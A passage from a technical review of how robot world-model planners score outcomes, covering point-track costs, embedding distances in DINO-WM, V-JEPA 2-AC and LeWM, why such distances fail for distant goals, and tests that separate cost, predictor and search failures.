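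In simulation, PointCast's planner pushed a T-shaped block to a pose 10 to 20 cm away with an average error of 1.39 cm per point. With the same planner and cost but the weakest of the four rival predictors, the error was 9.52 cm, so a point cost still depends heavily on the prediction model. The planner also dragged a cloth from 27.8 cm away to within 2.09 cm of its target, but that measurement compares shapes without pairing the points, so it would miss swapped corners. On a real robot, Ye and colleagues show the block push only as a demonstration and locate the points by fitting the block's known shape to the depth data.

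When a model moves each point separately, the points can drift apart, and the planner then scores an object that has changed shape. *ORD-WM* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by predicting one shift and one rotation for each object. After ten steps, its error on moving points was 7.7 mm, against 79.6 mm for a version of PointWorld adapted to the same data. Over full recordings of about 170 steps, the errors were 37.6 mm and 225.7 mm. The method assumes rigid objects, so unlike PointCast it cannot handle cloth and rope.

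Generating targets is one way to avoid the burden of setting them by hand. In *Dream2Flow*, Dharmarajan, Huang and colleagues (2025) give a video generator a picture of the scene and an instruction. They track the object's points through the resulting video, add estimated depth and use the three-dimensional tracks as moving targets. The objective is to minimize the squared distance between each object point and its target at each moment. The tracks also specify the path to the goal, which a single goal image can't do.

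On a real robot, Dream2Flow put bread in a bowl in 8 of 10 trials, opened a toaster oven in 8 of 10 and covered a bowl with a scarf in 3 of 10. Across 60 real trials, Dharmarajan and colleagues traced 12 failures to the generated video, 4 to lost tracks and 4 to the robot's execution, so most failures arose before planning began. In half of the 12 video failures, the generator deformed an object or added a new one. With two other generators, oven successes fell from 8 to 4 and 2, partly because their videos showed the door turning about the wrong axis. To catch such errors, *3DFlowAction* (2025) draws the object in its predicted final position and asks the language model GPT-4o whether the system should predict the motion again.

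Many recent systems use point tracks for something other than the planning cost. *Point Tracking Improves World Action Models* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to predict images, tracks and actions together. In *TrAct* (2026), a policy proposes several actions with their tracks, a video model turns the tracks into future frames, and a separate reward selects the action. Here the tracks make the prediction more precise but don't define success.

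Planners also still compare whole images, mostly using an encoder's features instead of raw pixels. *DDP-WM* (2026) compares the pixels of the current picture with those of the goal image, marks the regions where they differ and computes the cost only from the features in those regions. This removes noise from the static background. But the marked regions also include the arm if its pose differs between the two pictures, and they leave out a glass that looks the same in both. The cost therefore doesn't penalize a plan for knocking the glass over. It includes the glass only when the robot takes its next picture, after the glass has fallen.

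## Measuring distance between embeddings

A planner can also compare embeddings instead of pixels. If z_g is the embedding of the goal image and ẑ_H is the embedding predicted after H actions, the planning cost is usually one of two distances:

C = Σ over i of (ẑ_H,i − z_g,i)² (squared Euclidean distance)

C = Σ over i of |ẑ_H,i − z_g,i| (L1 distance)

If ẑ_H is (1, 4, 2) and z_g is (1, 1, 3), the first cost is 0 + 9 + 1 = 10 and the second is 0 + 3 + 1 = 4. Neither formula has learned parameters, so how well each cost ranks outcomes depends on where the encoder places images relative to each other. Nobody trained the four encoders below to place images so that these costs rank outcomes well.

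### Four systems that plan this way

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses an existing image encoder for planning. Three later systems differ from it mainly in the encoder and the form of the distance.

| System | Encoder | What training minimises | Planning cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | DINOv2, fixed | Squared error of the next frame's features | Squared Euclidean |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | V-JEPA 2, fixed | L1 error of the features one and two steps ahead | L1 |
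| Best versions in Terver and colleagues | DINOv2 in simple simulations, DINOv3 for realistic images, both fixed | Squared error up to two steps ahead (simulation) or six (real video) | Squared Euclidean |
| LeWM | Learned together with the predictor | Squared error of the next embedding, plus a term that spreads the embeddings out | Squared Euclidean |

DINOv2 is a general-purpose network trained on about 142 million images. It divides an image into small square patches and outputs a list of numbers for each patch. Zhou and colleagues trained only a predictor, separately for each environment, and tested it on 50 pairs of start and goal images per task. The planner solved 98% of problems in a maze, 96% in Wall (two rooms joined by a door), 92% with a two-joint arm and 90% on PushT. DreamerV3, an older world model that normally learns from rewards, learned from the same recordings without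 rewards. It solved every Wall problem but only 30% of those on PushT.

When Zhou and colleagues used a DINO encoder's single summary list for the whole image instead of patch embeddings, success fell to 58% on Wall and 44% on PushT. In the maze, every encoder they tried reached at least 94%. They suggest that a single list loses the spatial detail needed for manipulation. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distance measure, though, because changing the encoder also changes what the predictor must predict.

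V-JEPA 2-AC is the robot-control model in *V-JEPA 2*. Its encoder first learned to fill in hidden parts of more than a million hours of internet video, and the 62 hours of robot recordings trained only the predictor. The encoder turns each camera image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches with 1,408 numbers each, or 360,448 numbers. With a single goal image, the real arms reached the right position in every trial and grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. When either object started in the gripper, the arms moved it to a new place in 75% of trials. Octo, a policy that takes goal images and outputs actions without planning, also reached every position but grasped the cup in only 15% of trials and never grasped the box. The higher pick-and-place rates reported earlier required three goal images.

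Terver and colleagues varied design choices, including the distance measure, one at a time. Their best model solved 78.8% of Wall problems with squared Euclidean distance and 46.7% with L1 distance. On PushT the gap was smaller, at 70.2% against 63.4%. One possible reason is that squaring gives less weight to small errors spread across the image. An error of 0.1 in each of 200 numbers adds 20 to the L1 distance but only 2 to the squared distance, whereas a misplaced object that changes four numbers by 3 adds 12 to the L1 distance and 36 to the squared distance.

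Terver and colleagues also retested DINO-WM, which solved 64.1% of Wall problems and 66.0% of PushT problems, well below the original figures. In these tasks, their planner executed one 30-step plan without replanning, and they averaged the results over the last ten passes through the training data. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model. In a simulated kitchen, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded at placing objects 33.1% of the time, slightly more than their own best model at 30.7%.

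LeWM is much smaller, with 15 million parameters, and it learns its encoder from the recordings of the task environment. Its training loss is

‖ẑ_t+1 − z_t+1‖² + 0.1 × SIGReg(z)

SIGReg is the term that keeps the embeddings spread out. It projects a batch of embeddings onto 1,024 random directions, measures how much each set of projected values differs from a standard bell curve, and averages the results. If every projection follows that curve, the embeddings form a round cloud in which each of the 192 coordinates has a variance of 1 and is independent of the others.

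On PushT, Maes and colleagues report success rates of 96% for LeWM, 92% for DINO-WM and 78% for PLDM, an earlier model that also learned its own encoder. They tested three training runs of each model on the same 50 problems, so LeWM's lead over DINO-WM is two problems per run. LeWM also did better than both on Reacher. DINO-WM did slightly better than LeWM on Cube, and both other models beat LeWM on TwoRoom, the simplest of the four tasks.

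### What embeddings improve over pixels

Embeddings can leave out details that affect a pixel cost. Maes and colleagues changed an object's colour partway through some recordings and abruptly moved objects to random places in others, then measured the distance between the predicted and actual embeddings. The distance spiked clearly after the moves in all three environments they tested, but the colour change had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The planning cost uses the same kind of distance, so a change in colour probably adds little to it. This helps when the lighting changes, but it is a problem when the task depends on colour, such as fetching a red block.

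Training a model to reproduce pixels can make planning worse. When Maes and colleagues added an image reconstruction loss to LeWM, its success rate on PushT fell from 96% to 86%. Zhou and colleagues also found that a reconstruction loss hurt their predictor.

Embedding distance can also show the planner which way to move where pixel error is flat. In three reaching tasks with V-JEPA 2-AC, the gripper got steadily closer to its goal and ended less than 4 cm away. The researchers also plotted the planning objective for many possible movements in one of these tasks. It varied fairly smoothly, and its minimum was in the correct direction but at about half the correct distance, an error that replanning can correct.

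Planning in a compact embedding is also fast. LeWM plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which predicts about 200 times as many lists of numbers per image. V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds per action, whereas a planner built on the video generator Cosmos needed four minutes and failed every pick-and-place trial. The Cosmos planner also compared embeddings and could evaluate only a tenth as many candidates, so this comparison doesn't test embeddings against pixels.

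Embeddings may lack information relevant to the task. A small network can recover the cube's position almost perfectly from LeWM's embeddings of Cube (correlation 0.999), but it recovers the cube's rotation about the vertical axis very poorly (0.16). It does only somewhat better on rotation with DINO-WM's features (0.30). If the goal image shows the cube at a particular angle, neither model's cost is likely to reflect that angle well. With patch features, the cost weights all patches equally, so a large arm can outweigh a small object, as it does with pixels.

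### Close in appearance, far in steps

The losses in the table compare each prediction with the embedding the model should have predicted. Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond a Single Latent Space* that these losses don't require the distance between two remote states to reflect the number of actions between them. *Temporal-Distance JEPA* describes the Euclidean distance as a by-product of learning the embedding, and therefore changes the training.

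Suppose the goal lies just behind a wall. Outcome A leaves the agent against the near side of the wall, at an embedding distance of 2 from the goal but 20 steps away by the route around the wall. Outcome B leaves it near the doorway, at an embedding distance of 8 but only 8 steps away. A planner that minimizes squared distance picks A, because 4 is less than 64. Terver and colleagues describe this failure in the Wall environment, where the agent runs into the wall and doesn't get through the door.

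The distance still carries some information about steps. If no single action moves the embedding by more than δ, then n actions can't move it by more than nδ. The number of steps to the goal therefore satisfies

n ≥ ‖z − z_g‖ / δ

With δ = 1, outcome A needs at least 2 steps and outcome B at least 8. A large distance therefore means that the goal is many steps away, but the goal can also be many steps away when the distance is small. This can mislead the search, which selects outcomes with small distances.

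### Coordinates that have nothing to do with the task

SIGReg's target, a round cloud with variance 1 in each coordinate, makes it easy to calculate how far apart two unrelated images should be. In one coordinate, the difference between two independent values has a variance of 2, so the squared difference averages 2. For a bell curve, the variance of that squared difference is 2 × 2² = 8. Over 192 coordinates, the squared distance has

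mean = 192 × 2 = 384

standard deviation = √(192 × 8) ≈ 39

Suppose that outcome A is better than outcome B in the respects that matter, and that this lowers its squared distance by 10. If everything else in the two embeddings varies independently, the difference between their squared distances has a standard deviation of 48. Outcome A then has the smaller squared distance in only about 58% of cases.

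In practice the problem is usually milder, because all candidates start from the same picture. A poster on the wall adds the same amount to every cost and doesn't affect the ranking. If only ten irrelevant coordinates differ between the candidates, the standard deviation falls to about 11, and the better outcome ranks higher roughly four times out of five. The ranking is distorted by things the actions change without advancing the task, such as the arm's pose. Shortening the embedding may not help, since Maes and colleagues found that LeWM did worse on PushT with fewer than about 184 coordinates.

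A similar calculation shows why distant goals become hard to tell apart. If values of the same coordinate k steps apart have a correlation of r_k, the expected squared distance is 2 × 192 × (1 − r_k). If the correlation is 0.9 after one step, 0.9² after two and so on, the expected squared distance grows as follows.

| Steps apart | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 10 | 250 |
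| 25 | 356 |
| 50 | 382 |
| 100 | 384 |

The average cost is only 2 lower at 50 steps from the goal than at 100, while the cost of individual states varies by about 39. Zhao and colleagues describe this as distances concentrating around a fixed value that depends on the number of dimensions. When they moved the goal from 50 to 100 steps away, LeWM's success rate fell from 61.5% to 27% on TwoRoom and from 56% to 20% on PushT, but rose slightly on Cube, from 51.3% to 54.2%. More distant goals can also make prediction and search harder, so the distances may explain only part of these drops.

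A larger encoder can make the problem worse. In one simulated reaching task, Terver and colleagues found that the relative differences in distance to the goal were about ten times smaller with a large encoder than with a small one. They also saw arms get close to the goal and then oscillate, because the last small movements hardly changed the embedding.

Their remedy was to add the robot's own position readings to the cost, with a weight of 0.1:

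C = d(images) + 0.1 × d(robot positions)

This helped with reaching tasks, where the arm's position is the goal. In a task such as setting a table, it would make whatever pose the arm happened to have in the goal image an explicit part of the objective.

### Straight lines across a curved surface

In TwoRoom, only the agent's position changes, and it can vary in two directions, so the embeddings of all possible images form a two-dimensional sheet within the 192-dimensional embedding space. Most points in that space don't correspond to any image the camera could take. Euclidean distance is the length of a straight line through the space, but as the agent moves, its embedding can only move along the sheet.

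Suppose the embeddings lie along a 300° arc of a circle of radius 1, each step covers 10°, and the goal is at one end of the arc.

| State | Steps to the goal | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Near the goal | 3 | 0.52 |
| Middle of the horseshoe | 15 | 1.93 |
| Opposite end | 30 | 1.00 |

For the nearby state, the straight line is only about 1% shorter than the arc. Farther away, the planner ranks the opposite end above the middle, even though the opposite end is twice as many steps from the goal. This can happen without a wall, because the encoder has bent the sheet.

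SIGReg may encourage such bending, because it pushes the embeddings toward a round cloud in 192 dimensions, a shape that a flat sheet can't match. Maes and colleagues suggest this mismatch as a possible reason for LeWM's weak results on TwoRoom. The embedding does contain the position, since a linear formula recovers it with a correlation of 0.996. The replacement objectives that You and colleagues tried on TwoRoom measure distance along the sheet instead.

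As LeWM trained on PushT, successive steps of its embedding pointed in increasingly similar directions, although no term in the loss required this. Straighter paths make Euclidean distance more reliable over short stretches, but they can still contain a large bend. The horseshoe has such a bend, yet the cosine between its consecutive steps is 0.985.

### The same distance in both directions

The Euclidean distance from a to b always equals the distance from b to a, but many actions are harder to reverse than to perform. A robot can drop and break a glass in one step but can't put the pieces back together. In PushT, the agent can push the block but can't pull it, so a block it pushes into a corner may be stuck there.

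Suppose a ball falls from a shelf to the floor in one step, and the robot needs 12 steps to put it back. A symmetric distance must assign the same number to both trips. The number with the smallest total squared error is 6.5, which is wrong by 5.5 steps in each direction. More training data can't remove this error, because it comes from the distance formula.

If the goal image shows the ball on the shelf, a ball on the floor directly below may be closer to the goal in embedding space than a ball still in the gripper across the room. The planner then ranks dropping the ball there above holding it. Replanning after each action can correct many mistakes, but only those the robot can undo. If the ball has rolled under a cupboard, the robot can't recover it by replanning.

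### Detours and the planning horizon

Even if an embedding represented positions perfectly, a planner that used distances in it would have trouble with a doorway. For example, suppose an agent is in column 1 of a grid and its goal is in column 3, both in row 0. Column 2 is a wall with a single opening in row 5. The agent moves one square per step, and the objective is to minimize the squared distance to the goal.

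| Steps taken | Column and row | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 1, 5 (beside the opening) | 29 |
| 7 | 3, 5 (through the opening) | 25 |
| 10 | 3, 2 | 4 |
| 11 | 3, 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 3, 0 (goal) | 0 |

Staying in place has a score of 4, where lower is better. If the planner scores only the last predicted position, the detour gets a lower score only when the planning horizon is at least 11 steps. With a horizon of 5, the agent stays where it is, and replanning gives the same result every time.

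Summing the cost of every step puts the detour at an even greater disadvantage. The detour totals 156, while staying put adds 4 per step, so the planner chooses the detour only if its horizon is at least 40 steps.

In Terver and colleagues' experiments, how well such a cost worked depended on the search method. Gradient descent, which changes the plan only in directions that immediately lower the cost, solved 1.1% of Wall problems with their best model. CEM, which can sample a complete route through the door, solved 78.8% with the same model and cost. In a simulated reaching task, where the arm can move directly toward the goal, the two methods had similar success rates of 55.3% and 58.2%.

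A longer horizon also lets prediction errors accumulate, and Terver and colleagues derive a limit on them. If each prediction adds an error of at most ε, and the predictor enlarges existing errors by a factor of at most Λ, the error after H predictions is at most

ε × (Λ^H − 1) / (Λ − 1)

With ε = 1 and Λ = 1.2, this limit is 7.4 after 5 predictions and 32 after 11. These are worst cases, and a model that predicts the effect of several actions at once needs fewer predictions to cover the same time. But a longer horizon also makes the search harder, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

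Many tests avoid goals that require detours longer than the planning horizon. Terver and colleagues chose PushT goals that the agent could reach within one horizon because their planners did poorly on longer problems. The extra goal images for V-JEPA 2-AC served the same purpose in pick-and-place tasks.

Vesessook and Yang note in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* that when a robot replans before finishing a plan, the usual cost scores a state the robot may never reach. They scored the predicted state at the point of replanning instead, which fixed the failures they had found on PushT and TwoRoom. Adding up the cost over all steps also helped in their tests, so the doorway example isn't a general argument against adding it up.

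### LeMario

*LeMario* (Bai, 2026), a reproduction of LeWM from July 2026, shows how a model can predict well and still get stuck. Bai rebuilt the architecture from scratch and trained it on 737,134 frames of the video game Super Mario Bros., taken from 280 episodes across 32 levels. The predictor received the buttons pressed over five frames at a time.

Neighbouring frames of the game look so similar that a model can be accurate by predicting no change. Bai therefore compared LeMario with this baseline and tested it with shuffled button presses. On episodes outside the training data, LeMario's predictions depended on the button presses and were more accurate five steps ahead than those of the simple alternatives.

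Planning with goal images worked at short range. In two tests, Mario finished two and five pixels from the target. When Bai moved the goal farther into the level, Mario couldn't reliably jump over the first major obstacle or find the way to a single distant goal image. Bai concluded that the model had learned to predict the game but not to make progress through it.

Several of the problems above could contribute to this. A distant goal image shows different scenery, so every reachable outcome may look about equally different from it. Mario may have to back up for a running jump, which at first makes the picture less like the goal. The game never scrolls back to the left, so some moves are irreversible. The goal image also includes the clock and the score, which have nothing to do with where Mario should go.

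The failure alone doesn't show which of these matters most, or whether the distance caused it. Mario would also stay in front of the obstacle if the predictor got the jump wrong or the search never sampled a jump with the right timing.

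## Finding out whether the cost, the predictor or the search has failed

LeMario's failure at the first obstacle could have come from the cost, the predictor or the search, and fixing the wrong one would waste effort.

Five tests narrow down the cause:

1. Plot the cost against the true distance to the goal.
2. Compare long predictions with the assumption that nothing moves.
3. Replace the predictor with the simulator.
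4. Enlarge the search.
5. Replace only the cost.

Several of these tests need the true state of the scene, so almost all of the results below come from simulation.

### Image quality and planning success

An older way to judge a video predictor was to measure how closely its frames resembled real ones. *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (Tian, Finn and Wu, 2023) tested whether such scores indicate how well a predictor works for planning. Its benchmark, VP², contains 310 simulated problems in 11 task categories and fixes everything except the video model. The planner uses MPPI. The cost is squared pixel error for pushing tasks, and for desk tasks it also includes the output of a success classifier.

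Tian and colleagues trained three versions each of two video models, FitVid and SVG′. One version minimised only squared pixel error, another added a small penalty for differences that people tend to notice, and the third made that penalty large. The table shows some of the results. FVD is a common measure of how realistic a video looks, and lower values are better.

| Task | Model and extra penalty | FVD | Planning success |
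|---|---|---|---|
| Open a slide | SVG′, small | 4.9 | 10% |
| Open a slide | SVG′, none | 22.5 | 58% |
| Push a red button | FitVid, large | 6.8 | 32% |
| Push a red button | SVG′, none | 10.6 | 70% |
| Push an upright block off the table | FitVid, large | 7.3 | 83% |
| Push an upright block off the table | FitVid, none | 20.5 | 50% |

On the slide task, the model with the best FVD of the six was among the worst for planning, while on the upright block task the model with the best FVD had the highest success. Two other image scores were no more reliable across tasks. One prediction was sharp but physically impossible because it showed the slide moving by itself, so a planner using it need not choose an action that pushes the slide.

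VP² also included a planner that used the simulator in place of the video model, to show how much perfect prediction could improve performance. The learned models performed nearly as well as the simulator on the easiest task, pushing a blue button, but much worse on most of the others.

Later benchmarks had similar results. *World-in-World* (2025) found that task success depends more on how well a model responds to the given actions than on how good its pictures look. In *WorldArena* (2026), the commercial video generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the highest visual scores but did little better than other models on measures specific to robots. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), models built for robots were more than three times as good as these two generators at predicting trajectories.

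### Checking the evaluation first

A low success rate can also come from how the test is set up. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt LeWM for TwoRoom and also tested the weights that Maes and colleagues had released. The published material describes two tests. The usual test places the goal 25 steps ahead and allows 50 steps to reach it, while the other places the goal 100 steps ahead and allows 150. The released weights solved 84% of problems in the usual test and 14% in the other, and only the 84% result matches the published figure of about 87%.

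The 100-step goals are also unusual. No recording in the data set has more than 101 frames, so a goal 100 frames after the start can come only from the 6,056 episodes that ran to the time limit. The policy that produced the recordings reached its own target in only 91 of those episodes, so the goal image usually shows wherever the agent was when time ran out. The agent can still reach that place, but often by a much shorter route than the recorded one.

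Mistakes in the input can also look like a weak model. In an early attempt, Singh passed actions to the released model at the wrong scale and measured a success rate of 46% instead of 84%, even though every automatic check had passed. The mistake was visible in the pattern of results. Successes came unusually fast, and in 22 of the 27 failures the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started, as if the model were predicting too little movement for each action.

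### Plotting the cost against the true distance

A planning cost can guide the agent only if it rises with the remaining distance to the goal. Singh measured this relationship in a second study from August 2026, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, using the model he had trained. That model solved 94% of TwoRoom problems with goals 25 steps away but only 26% at 100 steps. He rendered the agent at recorded positions, encoded the images and compared 7,140 pairs. The measurement requires no planning and runs on a laptop.

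| True distance (arena units) | Average embedding distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

The embedding distance rises quickly over the first few dozen units of true distance, is almost flat by about 80 and falls beyond about 120. Its correlation with true distance over all pairs is 0.426. The plateau is close to 19.6, the square root of the squared distance of 384 calculated earlier for two unrelated images. Far from the goal, this cost barely changes as a planner approaches the goal, and the planner can lower it by moving away.

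The failures fit this curve. The planner solved every 100-step problem with a goal less than 60 units away, 37% of those with a goal between 60 and 100 units away, and 6% of those between 100 and 140. In 26 of 37 failures, the agent ended farther from the goal than it had started.

The embedding contained the agent's position, but Euclidean distance reflected it poorly. Like Maes and colleagues before him, Singh could recover the position with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the embedding's 192 numbers. He fitted the probe on 350 images and tested it on 150 others, where it had an R² of 0.992 (1 would be perfect) and an average error of 1.7 units. The released weights gave nearly the same results, with a correlation of 0.388 and a probe R² of 0.963. If the probe had failed, retraining the encoder would have been much more promising than changing the distance formula.

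You and colleagues mapped the cost in TwoRoom by placing the agent at 1,882 positions and computing the cost of each for a given goal. Every map had a low-cost region around the goal but also others far from it, and in every failed episode the agent got stuck on the way. In three failures they examined, the agent stopped at positions among the lowest-cost 3%, 5% and 30% of the map, though the goal was still 83 to 109 pixels away by the shortest route. For one goal, the cost ranked positions well within 12 pixels of the goal (rank correlation 0.91) but not over the whole arena (−0.17). On the other three LeWM tasks, the typical cost also stopped rising beyond a short distance from the goal.

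Such plots compare states from all over the arena, whereas the planner has to rank outcomes that all start from the same picture. To test that ranking, Strohm and colleagues took 64 action sequences from the first round of the search in each of 30 scenes, scored them with the planner's cost, ran them in the simulator and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was 0.84 for their retrained LeWM and −0.02 for the original. One variant had a higher correlation, 0.88, but its planning success rate was 7.8 percentage points lower. The correlation is therefore useful for finding a broken cost, but not for choosing between two good ones.

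### Comparing long predictions with "nothing moves"

Prediction error has no natural scale, so a figure such as 0.05 says little by itself. A simple baseline supplies a scale:

error ratio = error of the prediction / error of assuming that nothing has moved

A ratio of 0 means a perfect prediction, and a ratio of 1 means the model does no better than repeating the current image. When Singh gave his model the recorded actions from validation clips, the ratio was 0.090 after 25 environment steps, 0.152 after 50 and 0.189 after 75. The planner predicts only 25 steps ahead, so the model's predictions stayed informative for three times as long as the planner needed. The predictor is therefore an unlikely cause of the failures at 100 steps.

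The ratio also helps find basic errors. The released LeWM weights have a one-step ratio of 0.41 when the image colours are normalised as in training, and 5.1 when they aren't. A predictor that does five times worse than assuming the image stays the same almost certainly has a fault in its input.

A low ratio doesn't guarantee good planning, though. Singh compared four versions of LeWM, including two from his early runs, in which he supplied the actions incorrectly during training.

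| Model | One-step error ratio | Rank correlation of embedding distance with true distance | Success at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early run with changed settings | 0.829 | 0.872 | 80% |
| Singh's first run | not reported | 0.846 | 66% |
| Singh's corrected run | 0.116 | 0.445 | 26% |
| Released weights | 0.410 | 0.423 | 14% |

Across the four models, success rises with the quality of the distance without exception. It doesn't rise with prediction accuracy, since the least accurate predictor gave the best planning results by far. This pattern doesn't establish a cause, because there were only four models, each was trained once, and several settings changed at once. Still, choosing the model with the lowest prediction error would have meant missing the best long-distance planner under the standard cost.

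Average error can mislead partly because an error that affects all candidate plans alike may not change their ranking. Suppose two plans would leave a block at 4 cm and 6 cm, and the goal is at 10 cm. One predictor outputs 5 and 7, and another outputs 5 for both. Every prediction is off by 1 cm, so the two predictors have the same mean squared error. But the first still ranks the plans correctly, while the second scores them equally.

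Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, split the error of four model families on four tasks into a part shared by the candidates and a part that differs between them. The shared part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the differences improved the ranking of candidates more than correcting only the shared part, although it left more total error. In a separate experiment with LeWM on PushT and Reacher, correcting the shared part worked better, so neither correction is always better. A large shared error can also change the ranking, for instance by moving one predicted outcome past the goal.

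The error ratio can also miss prediction errors that arise during the search, because it uses recorded actions. The search tries actions unlike any in the recordings as well, and the predictor may do much worse on those.

### Replacing the predictor with the simulator

Running candidate actions in a simulator, instead of predicting their results, can remove prediction error completely. You et al. copied the exact state of the scene for every candidate action sequence, ran the sequence in the copy and encoded the final image. They kept the encoder, cost and search the same. If the predictor had caused the failures, success should have risen sharply.

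| Task | Steps to the goal | Success with learned predictor | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 25 | 92% | 84% |
| TwoRoom | 75 | 24% | 19% |
| Cube | 25 | 44% | 56% |
| Cube | 100 | 31% | 38% |
| PushT | 50 | 43% | 58% |
| PushT | 100 | 14% | 13% |

These results use Euclidean distance, 100 problems per row and one run of the planner. Better predictions helped somewhat on Cube, and on PushT at 50 steps. On TwoRoom at 75 steps, planning still failed four times out of five with a perfect predictor.

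Exact predictions lowered success on TwoRoom. At 25 steps, the planner failed on 16 problems when it used the simulator, including 11 that it had solved with the learned predictor. In all 11, the agent stopped beside the doorway, between 32 and 68 pixels from the goal. From there, the true cost rises before it falls near the goal, so a planner with exact predictions stays put. You et al. suggest that errors in the learned predictor happened to help by sometimes giving a move toward the goal a lower cost than its true one.

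A version of the test that needs less computation skips the new search. Min and colleagues took 300 candidates from each of 64 starts and scored each one twice, once on the embedding that LeWM predicted and once on the embedding of the image that actually followed. On Reacher, the score's rank correlation with the true remaining error rose from 0.464 with the predicted embeddings to 0.975 with the actual ones, so the cost was sound and the predictions were at fault. On PushT it rose from 0.193 to 0.631, so the cost was partly at fault. On Cube it stayed near zero with both embeddings, for LeWM and for four other model families. LeWM's own search had already narrowed down these candidates, so a cost that can't order them may still separate good outcomes from very bad ones.

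The simulator test doesn't distinguish failures of the cost from failures of the search. Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, made the same replacement and got similar numbers, with success changing from 87.7% to 85.5% on TwoRoom and from 66.2% to 76.8% on Cube. But they attributed the failures to the search. In 86 of 87 failed TwoRoom episodes and 127 of 139 failed Cube episodes, none of the candidates they recorded reached the goal at either planning step. When some candidates did reach it, the cost almost always ranked one of them first.

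Both readings fit those counts, because a cost that favours the wrong side of the wall will leave CEM's later rounds with no candidate that goes through the door. Gao et al. started the search from a similar demonstration and added a learned score for promising actions, and success rose to 99.2% on TwoRoom and 94.7% on Cube. Because they changed both the search and the cost, their result doesn't show which reading is right. You et al. changed only the cost and, with the simulator, solved all the TwoRoom problems, so the ordinary search was sufficient at least on that task once the cost was better.

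A short planning horizon can also cause failure. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested a planner on 16 simulated manipulation tasks, with the real simulator as predictor and the true distances of hand and objects as the cost, which ruled out errors in the predictions or embeddings. The planner looked five steps ahead. It succeeded in 92% of trials when the target was five steps away and in 41% when it was twenty steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded in 40% at twenty steps. The cause is the same as in the doorway example, where a short horizon made a necessary detour look worse than staying put.

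When Alrasheed and colleagues extended the learned model's predictions to the goal, success on complete tasks rose from 30% to 47%. So if a perfect predictor doesn't help, it's worth trying a longer horizon before concluding that the encoder is at fault. A cost that measures the length of the remaining route can make the longer horizon unnecessary.

### Enlarging the search

An easy way to test the search is to increase the number of candidates, which changes only one setting. You et al. quadrupled the number of candidates for the planner that used Euclidean distance, testing it on the most distant goals of each LeWM task. Success rose by at most 3.2 percentage points, so the size of the search wasn't the main limit for those goals.

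*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a check that takes very little computation. For each failure, a sequence of actions known to solve the problem, usually from a demonstration, is scored with the planner's own cost. If its cost is lower than that of every candidate the planner tried, the planner would have chosen it, but the search missed it. Otherwise, the planner would have rejected this correct solution even if the search had found it.

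They used short tasks whose solutions fit within the planning horizon, with two models released by Terver and colleagues.

| Task and model | Failures | Known solution was cheaper (search failed) |
|---|---|---|
| PushT, DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall, DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld, DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |

On PushT, most failures came from the search. Trying four times as many candidates raised DINO-WM's successes from 62 to 70 out of 96, but gave JEPA-WM only two more. These results probably differ from those of You and colleagues because that study's hardest PushT goals were 100 steps away. Jia and colleagues found that doubling the distance to the goal turned half of DINO-WM's PushT failures into scoring failures.

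Metaworld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, gave the opposite result. The known solution had a true cost of 0, but the model predicted a cost of 0.58 for it and 0.32 for the plans the search chose. To find out whether the formula or the predictor was responsible, Jia and colleagues applied the same cost to the images that really followed. A successful plan had a lower cost than a failed one 94% of the time on real outcomes and 54% of the time on predicted ones, where guessing would give 50%. The predictor had therefore failed, while the formula was fine for these short tasks.

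A larger search can't repair that, because it also has more chances to find a plan that the model overrates. If the prediction errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the candidates are about equally good in reality, the cheapest of N candidates looks better than it is by about

σ × √(2 ln N)

That is 3.4σ for 300 candidates and 3.8σ for 1,200. On Metaworld, the larger search found plans with a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but DINO-WM's successes fell from 45 to 43. JEPA-WM's rose from 27 to 34, which could be due to chance.

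The type of failure also depends on the model, so a diagnosis made for one model doesn't carry over to another on the same task. Jia and colleagues kept PushT, the planner and the problems fixed while storing the predictor's numbers with decreasing precision. At six bits, most of DINO-WM's failures had already changed from missed solutions to wrongly scored ones. For JEPA-WM, this happened at four bits.

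### Replacing the cost with decoded positions or counted frames

The most direct evidence that the cost has failed is that another cost works with the same encoder, predictor and search. Singh tried two replacement costs on the 100-step TwoRoom problems.

One cost was the distance in the arena between the agent's predicted position and its goal position, which the linear probe decodes from the predicted and goal embeddings. Fitting the probe requires true positions. This cost suits TwoRoom because only the agent's position matters there.

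The other used no positions. Singh trained a small network to estimate, from the embeddings of two frames in the same recording, how many frames lay between them. The planner then minimised the estimated number of frames to the goal. On recordings the network hadn't seen, its estimates were off by 12.8 frames on average.

| Planning cost | Correlation with straight-line distance | Average cost for pairs across the wall, relative to pairs in the same room | Success at 100 steps |
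|---|---|---|---|
| Squared embedding distance | 0.43 | 0.96 | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 88% |
| Estimated number of frames | 0.82 | 1.24 | 98% |

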